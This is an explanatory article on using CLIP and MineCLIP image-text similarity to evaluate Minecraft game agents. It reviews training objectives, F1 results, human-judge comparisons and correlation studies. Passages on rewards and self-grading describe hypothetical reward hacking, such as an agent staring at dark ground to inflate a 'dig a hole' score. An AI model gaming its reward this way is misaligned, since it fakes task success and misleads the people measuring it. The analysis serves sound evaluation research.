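# CLIP similarity as a measure of whether a game agent has fulfilled an abstract instruction

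## How does image-text similarity become a score for an agent's success?

CLIP, a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers of equal length. OpenAI trained it to produce similar lists when the text describes the picture. Researchers also use CLIP to score game agents, which are programs that play a video game by processing what is on the screen and choosing actions. They give an agent an instruction in English, let it play, and use CLIP to compare screenshots of its play with the instruction. The more similar the two are, the higher the agent's score.

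Most of this work takes place in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and stack blocks in a vast generated world with no fixed goal. A few lines of code can check whether an agent has collected one stone, but there is no obvious way for code to check whether it has built a palace. Similarity scores are attractive mainly for instructions like the palace one. Their usefulness depends on how far an image's resemblance to the words is evidence that the agent carried out the instruction.

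### From a picture and a sentence to one number

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) grades image captions using a version of CLIP whose image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and whose image and text embeddings each have 512 numbers.

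The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (this is the dot product), and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The made-up embeddings in this example have three numbers instead of 512. The instruction "build a sandstone palace" has the embedding t = (2, 1, 2), a screenshot of a large sandstone building has v₁ = (2, 2, 1), and a screenshot of a forest has v₂ = (1, −2, 2). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its entries sum to 9. The dot product with t is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 for the building and 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 for the forest. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 3 × 3 = 9, gives the building a higher score (8/9,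 or 0.89) than the forest (4/9, or 0.44). The score depends only on the directions of the vectors, so doubling every number in v₁ would not change it, because the dot product and the length of v₁ would both double.

In practice, the cosines fall in a much narrower range. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a text, and their values generally ran from about zero to about 0.4. They therefore multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75, which should not be read as a grade of 75 percent. A positive cosine does not by itself indicate a match either. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that CLIP's encoders place images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so that even an unrelated picture and sentence have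 some positive similarity. A raw value therefore means little without the scores of unrelated pairs for comparison.

### What OpenAI trained CLIP to do

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to train a model to predict the words of each caption, but found this hard to scale, so they settled on the easier problem of predicting which whole caption belongs to which image.

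The training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, the computer takes the cosine of every image with every caption, a little over a billion values, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. For image i, with embedding vᵢ and true caption tᵢ, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

−log [ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

where j runs over all captions in the batch and s is a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption. It grows when the true pair moves closer together and also when the wrong captions move further away, so training does both. A mirror-image loss takes each caption and compares it with all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two. Machine-learning researchers call a loss of this type contrastive.

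This objective does not involve instructions, actions or success. CLIP's training texts accompany pictures, and an instruction is a different kind of sentence. *SpatialGrammar* (2026), a paper on generating 3D rooms from text, gives an example in which a user has asked for a TV stand and then types "Add a sofa". Comparing the finished room with "Add a sofa" would make little sense, so *SpatialGrammar* rewords the request as a caption of the whole scene, "A living room with a TV stand and a sofa", and computes the similarity with that. Anyone who scores a game agent also has to choose between the instruction and a caption, because "build a sandstone palace" and "a sandstone palace" generally have different embeddings.

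### The same screenshot against different competing texts

The fraction inside the loss is also used after training. To classify a picture, Radford and colleagues write a list of candidate texts, take the cosine between the picture and each text, multiply by the scale factor and apply a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

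*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores Minecraft agents this way using MineCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on Minecraft videos. MineCLIP takes 16 frames at a time instead of one picture. For the task "shear a sheep", it compares the frames with the instruction and with other texts such as "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The following cosines are invented, and the scale factor is 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed.

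| Text | Cosine with the agent's view | Probability, three texts | Probability, four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| shear a sheep | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| milk a cow | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| hunt a cow | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| hunt a sheep | 0.28 | not in the list | 0.70 |

The agent's view and its cosine with the instruction are the same in both columns of probabilities, but adding one close alternative text lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.26. If the instruction were the only text, its probability would be 1 whatever the picture showed. The score also depends on the scale factor. At about 14, the initial value Radford and colleagues used, the probability of "shear a sheep" in the three-text list is only 0.42.

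Fan and colleagues then subtract what blind guessing would earn. If P is the probability of the instruction and N the number of texts in the list, the score is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With three texts, the result is 0.84 − 0.33 = 0.51; with four, it is less than 0.01. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses the same formula for a baseline in its Minecraft experiments.

This kind of probability measures how well an image matches one text compared with the others on a list that someone has to write. The alternatives are easy to choose for shearing a sheep, because a player can do only a limited number of things with farm animals. It is much less clear which alternatives to list for a sandstone palace. Comparing it with other buildings tests whether the structure looks like a palace, but adding "a half-finished sandstone palace" to the list would also test whether it looks finished.

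### A metric after the attempt, or a reward during it

Researchers put the similarity score to two uses that make quite different demands on it.

When CLIP similarity is used as a metric, the score is computed after the agent has finished. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as a function that takes a task description and a trajectory, the record of one attempt from start to end, and returns a number for how good the attempt was. CLIP similarity can serve as that function, as can a vision-language model that outputs a judgment in words or points. The simplest version of the CLIP metric compares images of the end result with the text. *SceneAgent* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still does this for computer-generated game scenes, rendering each scene from four sides and from above and averaging the similarity over the five views.

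A trajectory needs more processing because it yields a score at every step, while the evaluator usually wants a yes or a no. Fan and colleagues average the scores over each trajectory, sort the averages of all attempts into two clusters, and put the cut-off halfway between the cluster centres. If the centres lie at 0.30 and 0.62, an attempt that averages above 0.46 counts as a success. The method always produces two clusters, so it would label some attempts successful even if all of them had failed. It therefore makes sense only for a collection that contains both successes and failures.

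The score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives a number at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones discounted. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward for a simulated humanoid robot as the plain cosine similarity between a camera image and a text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The program stores camera images as the robot acts. At intervals it runs a batch of them through CLIP, compares each with the task text, which needs embedding only once, and passes the resulting cosines to a standard learning algorithm as if they were the environment's own rewards.

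### Why anyone wants such a score

Many tasks can be scored without CLIP. Fan and colleagues divide the tasks in MineDojo, their collection of Minecraft challenges, into programmatic tasks and creative tasks. Each of the 1,581 programmatic tasks has a success function that takes the current state of the game and returns 0 or 1, depending, for example, on whether there is a gold pickaxe in the inventory. Programmatic scoring is still in use and can be fine-grained. In *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a scorer receives the true state of the world once a second (every 20 game ticks) and checks an agent's progress towards the game's final region against 22 milestones, each worth between 10 and 300 points.

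Even when success is easy to check, designing a reward for training takes extra work, because an agent rewarded only for success may never succeed by chance. For "milk a cow", Fan and colleagues wrote a formula that rewards the agent for reducing its distance to the nearest cow, which a sensor reads from the game's internal data, and adds 200 points for the milk. They supply such formulas for only a small subset of tasks because each takes so much care to write.

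MineDojo defines a creative task as one with no straightforward success test in code. It has 1,560 of these tasks, such as "Build a haunted house with zombie inside". The researchers thought up 216, drew 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. Some don't sound creative. "Find an ocean" is included because the simulator does not store where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, and scanning the whole map block by block would take too much computation.

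People can judge creative tasks, as they did in BASALT, a competition with four hard-to-specify Minecraft tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. A judge watches videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting point, says which did better, answers some specific questions and justifies the choice in writing. Sixty-five paid workers made 3,049 such comparisons, which took 5.12 minutes each on average and 273 hours in all. The organisers spent $14,849.16, or nearly five dollars a comparison. That is affordable once, at the end of a competition, but impractical during training, when an agent needs a reward at every step. Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 image-text pairs a minute with CLIP on a single consumer graphics card.

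### Abstract instructions and what a good proxy must do

An abstract instruction leaves much of the outcome unspecified, so many different results could fulfil it. *Creative Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two Minecraft instructions, "harvest a stone" and "build a sandstone palace". The first names a specific result, but the second doesn't specify how big the palace is, how many towers it has, whether there are rooms inside or where the door goes. The agent must decide all of this while placing hundreds of blocks.

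Zhang and colleagues use "creative task" only for tasks with abstract instructions, which is narrower than MineDojo's usage. "Find an ocean" is creative in MineDojo's sense because no code checks it, but it is hardly abstract, because an agent is either at an ocean or not, and oceans look much alike. A score that works for oceans therefore hasn't been shown to work for more abstract goals such as palaces.

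In principle, similarity to a text suits abstract instructions fairly well, because many different images can lie close to the same sentence. Comparing the agent's building with one reference picture of a palace would penalize every legitimate departure from that picture. Li and colleagues don't measure reconstruction error because several different scenes may satisfy one prompt. However, images of things that are *not* adequate palaces may lie just as close to the text as images of adequate ones.

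The score must meet three requirements to be a good proxy for fulfilment, meaning a stand-in that is easier to measure. At a minimum, it must rank attempts correctly, so that an attempt that fulfilled the instruction scores above one that did not. That would be enough to tell which of two agents did better on a given task. Testing the ranking on a creative task requires human labels, because there is no success function to test against. Rocamonde and colleagues, for instance, collected images of their robot that people had labelled as showing the goal or not, and measured how well the reward separated the two groups.

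Reporting a success rate requires a threshold that means the same thing across tasks, not just a correct ranking of attempts within each task. Suppose fulfilled attempts score 0.31 and unfulfilled ones 0.27 on one instruction, but 0.25 and 0.21 on another. The ranking is perfect on both, but a shared threshold of 0.26 would pass every failure on the first instruction and fail every success on the second. Setting a separate threshold for each instruction solves this only if someone has already labelled attempts at that instruction, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for using CLIP.

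A score used as a reward must also remain reliable when an agent optimises it. It may correctly sort attempts by agents that never trained on it, but training searches for whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that no one thought to put in a test set. Milani and colleagues discuss a much cruder measure for the BASALT house-building task, counting right mouse clicks as a rough proxy for the number of blocks a player has placed. They find the count useful for monitoring an agent's progress but warn against training on measures like this one, which are easy to exploit, since an agent can increase its clicks without building a house.

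## How well did MineCLIP agree with people in its makers' own tests?

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP against human labels in the paper that introduced it. Its labels matched the human ones almost perfectly on four tasks with plainly visible outcomes. On five more complex tasks, agreement ranged from excellent to poor. It was poorest for "build a house", probably the most open-ended instruction.

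### How MineCLIP differs from CLIP

CLIP learned from captioned pictures of every kind. Fan and colleagues looked for Minecraft footage with accompanying words on YouTube, where many players talk about what they are doing. They collected more than 730,000 videos with time-stamped transcripts, totalling 33 years of footage, and searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. They took 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of transcript around each match, picked a random moment within that stretch, and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video centred on that moment. This gave them 640,000 pairs of clip and text.

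The words and images are only loosely paired, since a player who mentions a door may have placed it a minute ago or may never place it. Nobody labeled whether players succeeded at anything. Like CLIP, MineCLIP learned which words tend to go with which images, and nothing in its training data distinguishes a finished house from one that a player only talks about.

To score an agent, MineCLIP takes the agent's latest 16 frames at 160 by 256 pixels. An image encoder turns each frame into an embedding of 512 numbers, and an aggregator merges the 16 embeddings into one. Two small extra layers adjust the result before it is compared with the text. The image and text encoders both start from OpenAI's weights, and Fan and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each, so most of MineCLIP's image processing still comes from CLIP. They used the same type of contrastive loss as CLIP, but with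 64 pairs on each of eight graphics processors. Each clip was therefore compared with at most 511 wrong texts at a time, against 32,767 in CLIP's training.

MineCLIP has two variants, which differ in the aggregator. The averaging variant takes the mean of the 16 frame embeddings. A mean doesn't depend on order, so a clip gets the same embedding whether it runs forwards or backwards, and a player laying a carpet can look the same as a player removing one. The attention variant is slower, but it passes the frames through two transformer layers, which weigh each frame in relation to the others and can use their order. The MineDojo code page offers the weights of both variants and a superset of the training clips.

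Both variants cover only a short stretch of play when they score an agent. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) ran MineDojo at 20 steps a second, so 16 consecutive frames cover 0.8 seconds of play. In training, by contrast, the 16 frames of a clip span 8 to 16 seconds.

### Two hundred labelled attempts per task

Fan and colleagues' main test used four creative tasks: finding a nether portal (a gateway to another world in the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole, and putting carpets on the floor of a house. People labelled 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. MineCLIP scored every step of an attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if its mean score was above a cut-off halfway between two cluster centres.

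Fan and colleagues report the agreement with the human labels as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of attempts declared successful that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that the model declared successful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of successes correctly identified, FP is the number of failures declared successful, and FN is the number of successes missed. Multiplying by 100 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

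An evaluator can get a respectable F1 while ignoring its input. If it answers "success" every time on this set, it identifies all 100 successes and makes 100 false positives, so its F1 is 200/300, or 66.7. Tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 50.

| Evaluator | Find nether portal | Find ocean | Dig hole | Lay carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, attention | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
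| Off-the-shelf CLIP | 48.7 | 98.4 | 80.6 | 54.1 |
| "Success" every time (calculated) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

MineCLIP's lowest figure, 97.4, amounts to about five mistakes in 200 attempts. Off-the-shelf CLIP, OpenAI's release without retraining on game footage, did nearly as well on oceans and clearly beat the constant answer on holes. On portals and carpets it was about as accurate as guessing. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's oceans and holes have textures similar to real ones. Nether portals exist only in the game, so CLIP's training pictures can have included few of them. On portals and carpets, at least, retraining on Minecraft videos turned a useless evaluator into an excellent one.

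F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake an evaluator makes. An evaluator that misses half of the successes but never passes a failure also gets 66.7 on this set, with no false positives instead of 100. Scores near 100 leave little room for either kind of mistake, but off-the-shelf CLIP's 80.6 on holes could come mostly from false positives or mostly from missed successes.

All four outcomes are easy to see. An agent that has found the ocean, for example, has water in front of it. A person could usually judge any of these attempts from a few well-chosen frames. The averaging variant's results fit this explanation, since it equalled or beat the attention variant on every task even though it discards the order of the frames. None of the four instructions is abstract in the way that "build a sandstone palace" is, because none requires the agent to design anything.

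The test may also have been easy if the failed attempts were obvious failures, but Fan and colleagues don't describe them. If most of the failed ocean attempts show an agent wandering across grassland, MineCLIP only had to distinguish water from grass. An agent standing at a pond, or looking into a natural cave when it should have dug a hole, would be a harder case. The portal task's description requires the agent to go through the portal, but MineCLIP compares the frames only with the text "find a nether portal".

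Finally, half of the attempts were successes, which is rare when someone tests a weak agent on a difficult task. An evaluator that labels every success correctly and mislabels 3 percent of failures as successes would get an F1 of 98.5 on 100 successes and 100 failures. If an agent succeeded twice in 200 attempts, the same evaluator would label both successes correctly but add about six false positives. Its F1 would fall to 40, and the measured success rate would be four times the true one.

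### Five harder tasks, with human players

A later version of the paper adds a test on five tasks that Fan and colleagues call "much more semantically complex". Four are building tasks, and the fifth is to ride a minecart. The researchers annotated 50 YouTube video segments for each task and again compared the models' outputs with the human labels.

| Evaluator | Farm | Fence | House | Minecart | Swimming pool |
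|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, attention | 78.7 | 91.4 | 63.7 | 95.9 | 85.0 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 73.4 | 83.1 | 37.4 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| Off-the-shelf CLIP | 62.5 | 24.5 | 52.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

These figures can be compared with the constant answer's 66.7 only if half of the attempts were successes. Fan and colleagues ran the models on the videos "against a negative set" but give neither its size nor its contents. It could consist of videos of other activities or of competing texts like "milk a cow" in the shearing example. If a share p of the videos are successes, answering "success" every time earns an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 40 when a quarter are successes and 86 when three quarters are. The attention variant's 63.7 on houses beats the constant answer only if successes made up less than about 47 percent of the videos, which readers can't check from the paper.

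The house figures are still poor, whatever the share was. The attention variant's F1 of 63.7 means that it made about 114 mistakes, counting both false positives and missed successes, for every 100 successes it correctly identified. The averaging variant made about 335 mistakes per 100. On minecarts, the attention variant made 9.

Within each task, all three models were tested on the same videos, so their scores can also be compared with one another. Retraining raised the F1 on fences from 24.5 to 83.1 or 91.4, depending on the variant. On houses, the averaging variant scored lower than the off-the-shelf CLIP it started from. The attention variant can use the order of frames, which may have helped it on houses, but this can't be a general advantage, because the averaging variant scored almost ten points higher on swimming pools. I wouldn't read much into the smaller gaps.

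With 50 videos per task, a few verdicts can change the F1 score substantially. If 25 of the videos were successes, an evaluator that identified 20 of them and made five false positives would have an F1 of 80. If it missed three more successes, its F1 would fall to 72.

The bigger limitation is that the videos show people playing rather than agents. People who upload house-building videos to YouTube can usually build a house, so the segments are unlikely to contain the failures agents produce. Zhang and colleagues found that their building agents sometimes made houses that were solid all the way through, and often broke holes in their own walls when they couldn't find a path to the next block. An evaluator that separates human house-building from other human activities may or may not reject such buildings.

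An agent's footage also looks different from a human player's, even before the agent has built anything. Fan and colleagues noticed that an agent in training moves the camera jerkily, while MineCLIP was trained on smooth human play, and that the quality of the reward "deteriorates significantly" as a result. They penalized abrupt changes of action to make the agent's videos smoother. An F1 score from YouTube segments may therefore overstate how well MineCLIP would judge an agent at the same task.

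### A cut-off that always finds successes

K-means clustering with two clusters turned MineCLIP's average scores into verdicts without using the human labels. It starts by placing two centres among the scores. It then assigns each attempt to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose six attempts to find an ocean all fail, with average scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. The last three are higher because the agent walked past a river. The centres settle at 0.06 and 0.13, so the cut-off is 0.095 and the three river attempts count as successes. This gives a measured success rate of 50 percent when the true rate is zero.

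If three attempts that did reach an ocean are added, with scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, the six failures form one cluster centred at 0.095, the successes form another centred at 0.82, and the cut-off rises to about 0.46. All nine verdicts are then correct. The river attempts change from success to failure only because the new attempts moved the cut-off.

This problem could not arise in the test with 200 labelled attempts, because people had chosen equal numbers of successes and failures. The F1 scores therefore show that MineCLIP's averages separate the two groups when both are present, which someone evaluating a new agent doesn't know. Reusing the cut-off from a labelled set would avoid the problem, but only where such labels exist.

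Averaging the score over the whole attempt can also cause mistakes. For example, an agent might score 0.05 while it searches for an ocean and 0.90 once it reaches the shore. In a one-minute attempt, it would average 0.76 if it arrived after 10 seconds and 0.19 if it arrived after 50. A cut-off of 0.46 would count the slower attempt as a failure, even though both found the ocean. MineCLIP's F1 on oceans was 100, so either the labelled set contained few such cases or they still scored higher than the failures.

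Malato and colleagues compared five agents by their average MineCLIP scores, without a cut-off, using the attention variant on two of the same tasks. The averages ranged from 19.82 to 20.47 for finding an ocean and from 20.20 to 20.97 for digging a hole. On the ocean task, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was smaller than the standard deviation of any one agent's scores. The agent with the second-highest ocean average had failed every attempt at four programmatic tasks and never found a cave in a separate experiment.

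Nobody labelled the ocean and hole attempts, so the five agents may really have been about equally good or bad at these two tasks. But the result is a reason not to quote MineDojo's F1 scores in support of just any MineCLIP score. The F1 scores apply to a whole procedure, including the wording of the instruction and the cut-off. Malato and colleagues used plain cosine similarity and a different wording, "Explore the world to find ocean."

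### Success rates from the model that supplied the reward

After the test on labelled attempts, Fan and colleagues used the attention variant to measure how often their trained agents succeeded at the same four tasks. These are the success rates in percent, by the model that supplied the reward during training:

| Reward during training | Find nether portal | Find ocean | Dig hole | Lay carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
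| MineCLIP, attention | 37.4 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 89.8 | 54.3 | 88.1 | 98.8 |
| Off-the-shelf CLIP | 26.3 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the top row, the same model provided the agent's training reward and judged its success. If an agent learned to stare at a patch of dark ground because this raised the score for "dig a hole", the reward would reinforce the habit and the evaluation would count it as success. The agreement with people on 200 labelled attempts doesn't protect against this unless those attempts include the same trick. The paper's programmatic tasks don't have this problem because code checks them.

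The middle row is somewhat more independent, since one variant supplied the reward and the other did the grading. It includes the 98.8 percent that Fan and colleagues highlight in the introduction to an earlier version of the paper. However, both variants started from the same CLIP weights and learned from the same clips, so they may well score the same scenes wrongly.

There is no direct evidence that the agents exploited MineCLIP on these tasks. The attention-trained agents found portals and oceans only about a third of the time, even by the measure they had trained on, so training didn't reliably find an easy trick, if one existed. The ranking of MineCLIP above off-the-shelf CLIP is also plausible, because CLIP's scores barely separated success from failure on carpets and portals. The exact percentages are much less certain. Human labels for the trained agents' attempts would have settled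 the matter for only about $2,000, assuming 100 attempts at each of the four tasks and the nearly five dollars per comparison that the BASALT organisers paid.

### Is the correlation "unknown"?

Zhang and colleagues reject MineDojo's metric in one sentence, saying that CLIP embedding similarity can provide only "some unknown correlation" between the instruction and the outcome. They don't run an experiment to support this.

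Fan and colleagues measured the relation between MineCLIP's score and the outcome on four tasks, with 200 labelled attempts each, and found it close to perfect. The objection that this relation is unknown is therefore too strong for those tasks. The relation might not hold for harder failures or for an agent trained to raise the score.

The objection is fair for Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Their 20 instructions describe buildings such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice" and a tall tower with glass windows, made mainly of leaves. The tower instruction requires an agent to get the shape, the windows and the material right. None of the nine texts in MineDojo's two tests combines requirements like this. The closest is "build a house", where MineCLIP did badly even on videos of human players. Zhang and colleagues also want to assess how good a building is, including its complexity and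 whether it has a usable entrance. An F1 score for yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether MineCLIP ranks two adequate houses in the right order.

Fan and colleagues went too far when they concluded from four tasks that MineCLIP was accurate enough to evaluate open-ended creative tasks in general. They were more cautious after the YouTube test, calling MineCLIP a "proof-of-concept step" and human judgment "a useful and important alternative". They expected more data and larger models to improve the agreement. Zhang and colleagues' replacement, a vision-language model, agreed with people in only 62.5 percent of head-to-head comparisons, so CLIP is not alone in agreeing poorly with people on abstract building tasks. But MineCLIP's near-perfect scores on oceans and carpets did not predict its performance elsewhere. When Zheng and colleagues later had it compare pairs of attempts from a collection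 spanning 60 tasks, its average F1 was 34.6.

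## What did later comparisons with human judges find?

MineCLIP's average of 34.6 comes from Minecraft Universe (MCU), a collection of 3,452 Minecraft tasks that Zheng and colleagues put together for testing agents. They also built a judge from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, and it agreed with people much more often than MineCLIP did. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper leaves out several details of the comparison. Correlations between CLIP similarity and human ratings are available only outside games, where they range from almost zero to about 0.44.

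### Sixty tasks and 236 pairs of attempts

Zheng and colleagues collected attempts by agents and people at 60 tasks. They report 500 attempts in total, although an appendix mentions ten per task, which would make 600. Twenty expert players, who had all passed a quiz about the game, each spent an hour judging the attempts. A website showed them two attempts at the same task side by side, made by two agents, two people or one of each.

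The players said which attempt was better on six dimensions: task progress, action control (avoiding irrelevant actions), material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. They could also answer "tie" or "both are bad", but Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs that had a winner.

In AutoEval, Zheng and colleagues' own judge, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, before it receives any video. For "build a house", the criteria for task progress are whether the agent has built four walls, a roof and a door. GPT-4o then receives the criteria and every thirtieth frame of the attempt (one frame per 1.5 seconds at the game's usual speed). It lists evidence from the frames and gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 on each dimension. The attempt with the higher score wins the pair. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the criteria.

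These are the F1 scores for predicting which attempt the players preferred:

| Evaluator | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval without criteria | 100 | 73 | 53 | 49 | 100 | 75.0 |
| AutoEval with criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP did as well as the full version of AutoEval on mining, and far better than the version without criteria. But it scored 45 to AutoEval's 85 on building, the category closest to abstract instructions.

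The averages weight each category equally, however many pairs it contains, so survival and exploration account for about 38 of the 49 points between MineCLIP and the full AutoEval. On building, crafting and mining alone, MineCLIP averages 54.0. AutoEval averages only slightly more, 58.3, when GPT-4o is given no list of criteria to check, and 73.3 when it is given one.

Zheng and colleagues report that AutoEval has 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings. This figure is the average of F1 scores on six dimensions: 84 for task progress, 86 for error recognition, 91 for material usage, 92 for efficiency, 96 for action control and 100 for creative attempts. MineCLIP's 34.6 should be compared with the 84, because task progress is the dimension closest to whether the agent did what it was told, and the paper has no results for MineCLIP on the other five.

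### How can a choice between two videos score zero?

F1 is a measure for yes-or-no questions, so using it for a choice between two videos requires deciding which answer counts as "yes". If that answer is "A is better", a true positive is a pair for which both the players and the evaluator chose A, and F1 is zero when there are no such pairs.

An evaluator that always chose B would therefore get an F1 of 0, even if B was the better attempt half of the time. It would get 66.7 if "B is better" counted as "yes", and averaging the two F1 scores would give 33.3. Zheng and colleagues don't say which convention they used. If they counted "A is better" as "yes", MineCLIP could have scored 0 on exploration and still been right about many of the pairs.

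Under the averaged version, a zero means that MineCLIP got every exploration pair wrong. Whether that is surprising depends on the number of pairs, which the paper and its appendices don't give for any category. With three pairs, random guessing would get them all wrong one time in eight. If exploration had an equal share of the 236 pairs, about 47, chance could not explain the result. MineCLIP would have to consistently score the worse attempt higher, and reversing its choices would make it a perfect evaluator on those pairs.

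Ties are another possible cause. Zheng and colleagues removed the players' ties but don't explain what they did when an evaluator rated two attempts equally. AutoEval could easily produce ties because it has only five possible scores per dimension. They also don't describe how they turned MineCLIP's scores into a choice between two attempts. If they first classified each video as a success or a failure, as Fan and colleagues did, two videos with the same verdict would tie.

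The figures for survival and exploration are therefore weak evidence about MineCLIP. Random guessing would usually score about 50, far above 0 or 11. The zero is also hard to reconcile with MineCLIP's perfect F1 score in MineDojo's test on finding an ocean, which is an exploration task. The results for building and crafting are easier to interpret. With scores of 45 and 44, MineCLIP did about as well as guessing.

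### Why the results are so far below MineDojo's

Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to separate successes from failures, which is easier than choosing the better of two attempts if the failures are obvious. Suppose accurate scores would be 0.8 for a finished hole and 0.2 for untouched ground. With a cut-off of 0.5, an evaluator whose scores are off by up to 0.2 still labels every attempt correctly. Now suppose one agent has built four walls of a house without a roof, and another has built only two walls. If accurate scores would be 0.45 for the first and 0.35 for the second, errors of up to 0.2 would often put them in the wrong order.

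MCU's pairs were easier than they could have been, because the players had a preference in each one. Some may have been very easy, such as a competent person against an agent that wandered off. This makes MineCLIP's near-chance results on building stronger evidence against it.

The tasks also differ. MineDojo's near-perfect scores came from four tasks with plainly visible outcomes, while MCU's 60 tasks include using a shield to ward off zombies. The later result looks like a sharp reversal mainly when compared with MineDojo's scores on simpler tasks, such as those involving oceans and carpets. MineCLIP had already done badly on "build a house" in MineDojo's second test, so its score of 45 for building in MCU is not surprising, although the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

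MCU's comparison tests whether an evaluator ranks attempts correctly, not whether the winner fulfilled the instruction. Discarding the "both are bad" answers also removed many of the cases in which neither attempt succeeded. Such cases are probably common with current Minecraft agents. When Zheng and colleagues had AutoEval grade four agents on building a waterfall, the agents' average scores for task progress were between 0.05 and 0.25. An evaluator could always choose the better of two such attempts and still be unable to detect that both had failed.

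### Which correlations have researchers published?

A correlation uses the whole range of scores, not just the winner of each pair. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and 0 if there is no linear relation. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the share of item pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

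Zheng and colleagues collected 227 human ratings of single attempts, on about 50 tasks, and correlated them with AutoEval's scores. The Pearson coefficient was highest for task progress, at 0.78, and lowest for creativity, at 0.63. Kendall's tau was 0.71 and 0.56 on the same two dimensions. Different people's ratings of the same attempt had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity, so AutoEval's correlations with human ratings were at most 0.06 lower than those between people.

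AutoEval's correlation with human judges is lowest on creativity, but its F1 is highest there, at 100. Both can be true because the F1 covers only pairs in which people chose a winner. AutoEval can match those choices and still rate the creativity of a typical attempt differently than people do.

The paper doesn't report a correlation between MineCLIP scores and human ratings, although MineCLIP scores every attempt and Zheng and colleagues had human ratings of them. Nobody else seems to have published a correlation between a CLIP-based score and human ratings of a game agent's attempts. The closest evidence comes from studies of pictures and 3D models.

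In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's cosine similarities with human ratings of 953 AI-generated paintings made from 73 prompts. The ratings came from an earlier survey, in which people looked at several paintings made from the same prompt and rated how well each one followed it (good, neutral or bad). Asperti and colleagues averaged the ratings for each painting. The correlation between these averages and CLIP's similarities was between 0.38 and 0.44 for all nine versions of CLIP they tried, compared with about 0.7 between different people. If anything, this comparison favors CLIP, because averaged ratings are less noisy than one person's and so easier to correlate with.

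The same versions of CLIP matched 87 to 90 percent of the paintings to the right prompt out of the 73, but they were much worse at measuring how well a painting met its prompt. For example, one prompt called for two knights fighting on horseback, and the painting showed only one knight. People marked it down, but its CLIP similarity didn't reflect the missing knight. The difference between MineDojo's test and MCU's is similar.

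People had also rated the paintings for visible defects such as extra fingers. Asperti and colleagues tried to predict these ratings from CLIP's image embeddings with a linear model and failed almost completely. Combining the human defect ratings with CLIP's similarity raised the correlation with the adherence ratings to between 0.45 and 0.50. CLIP's score therefore did not capture part of what people were penalizing.

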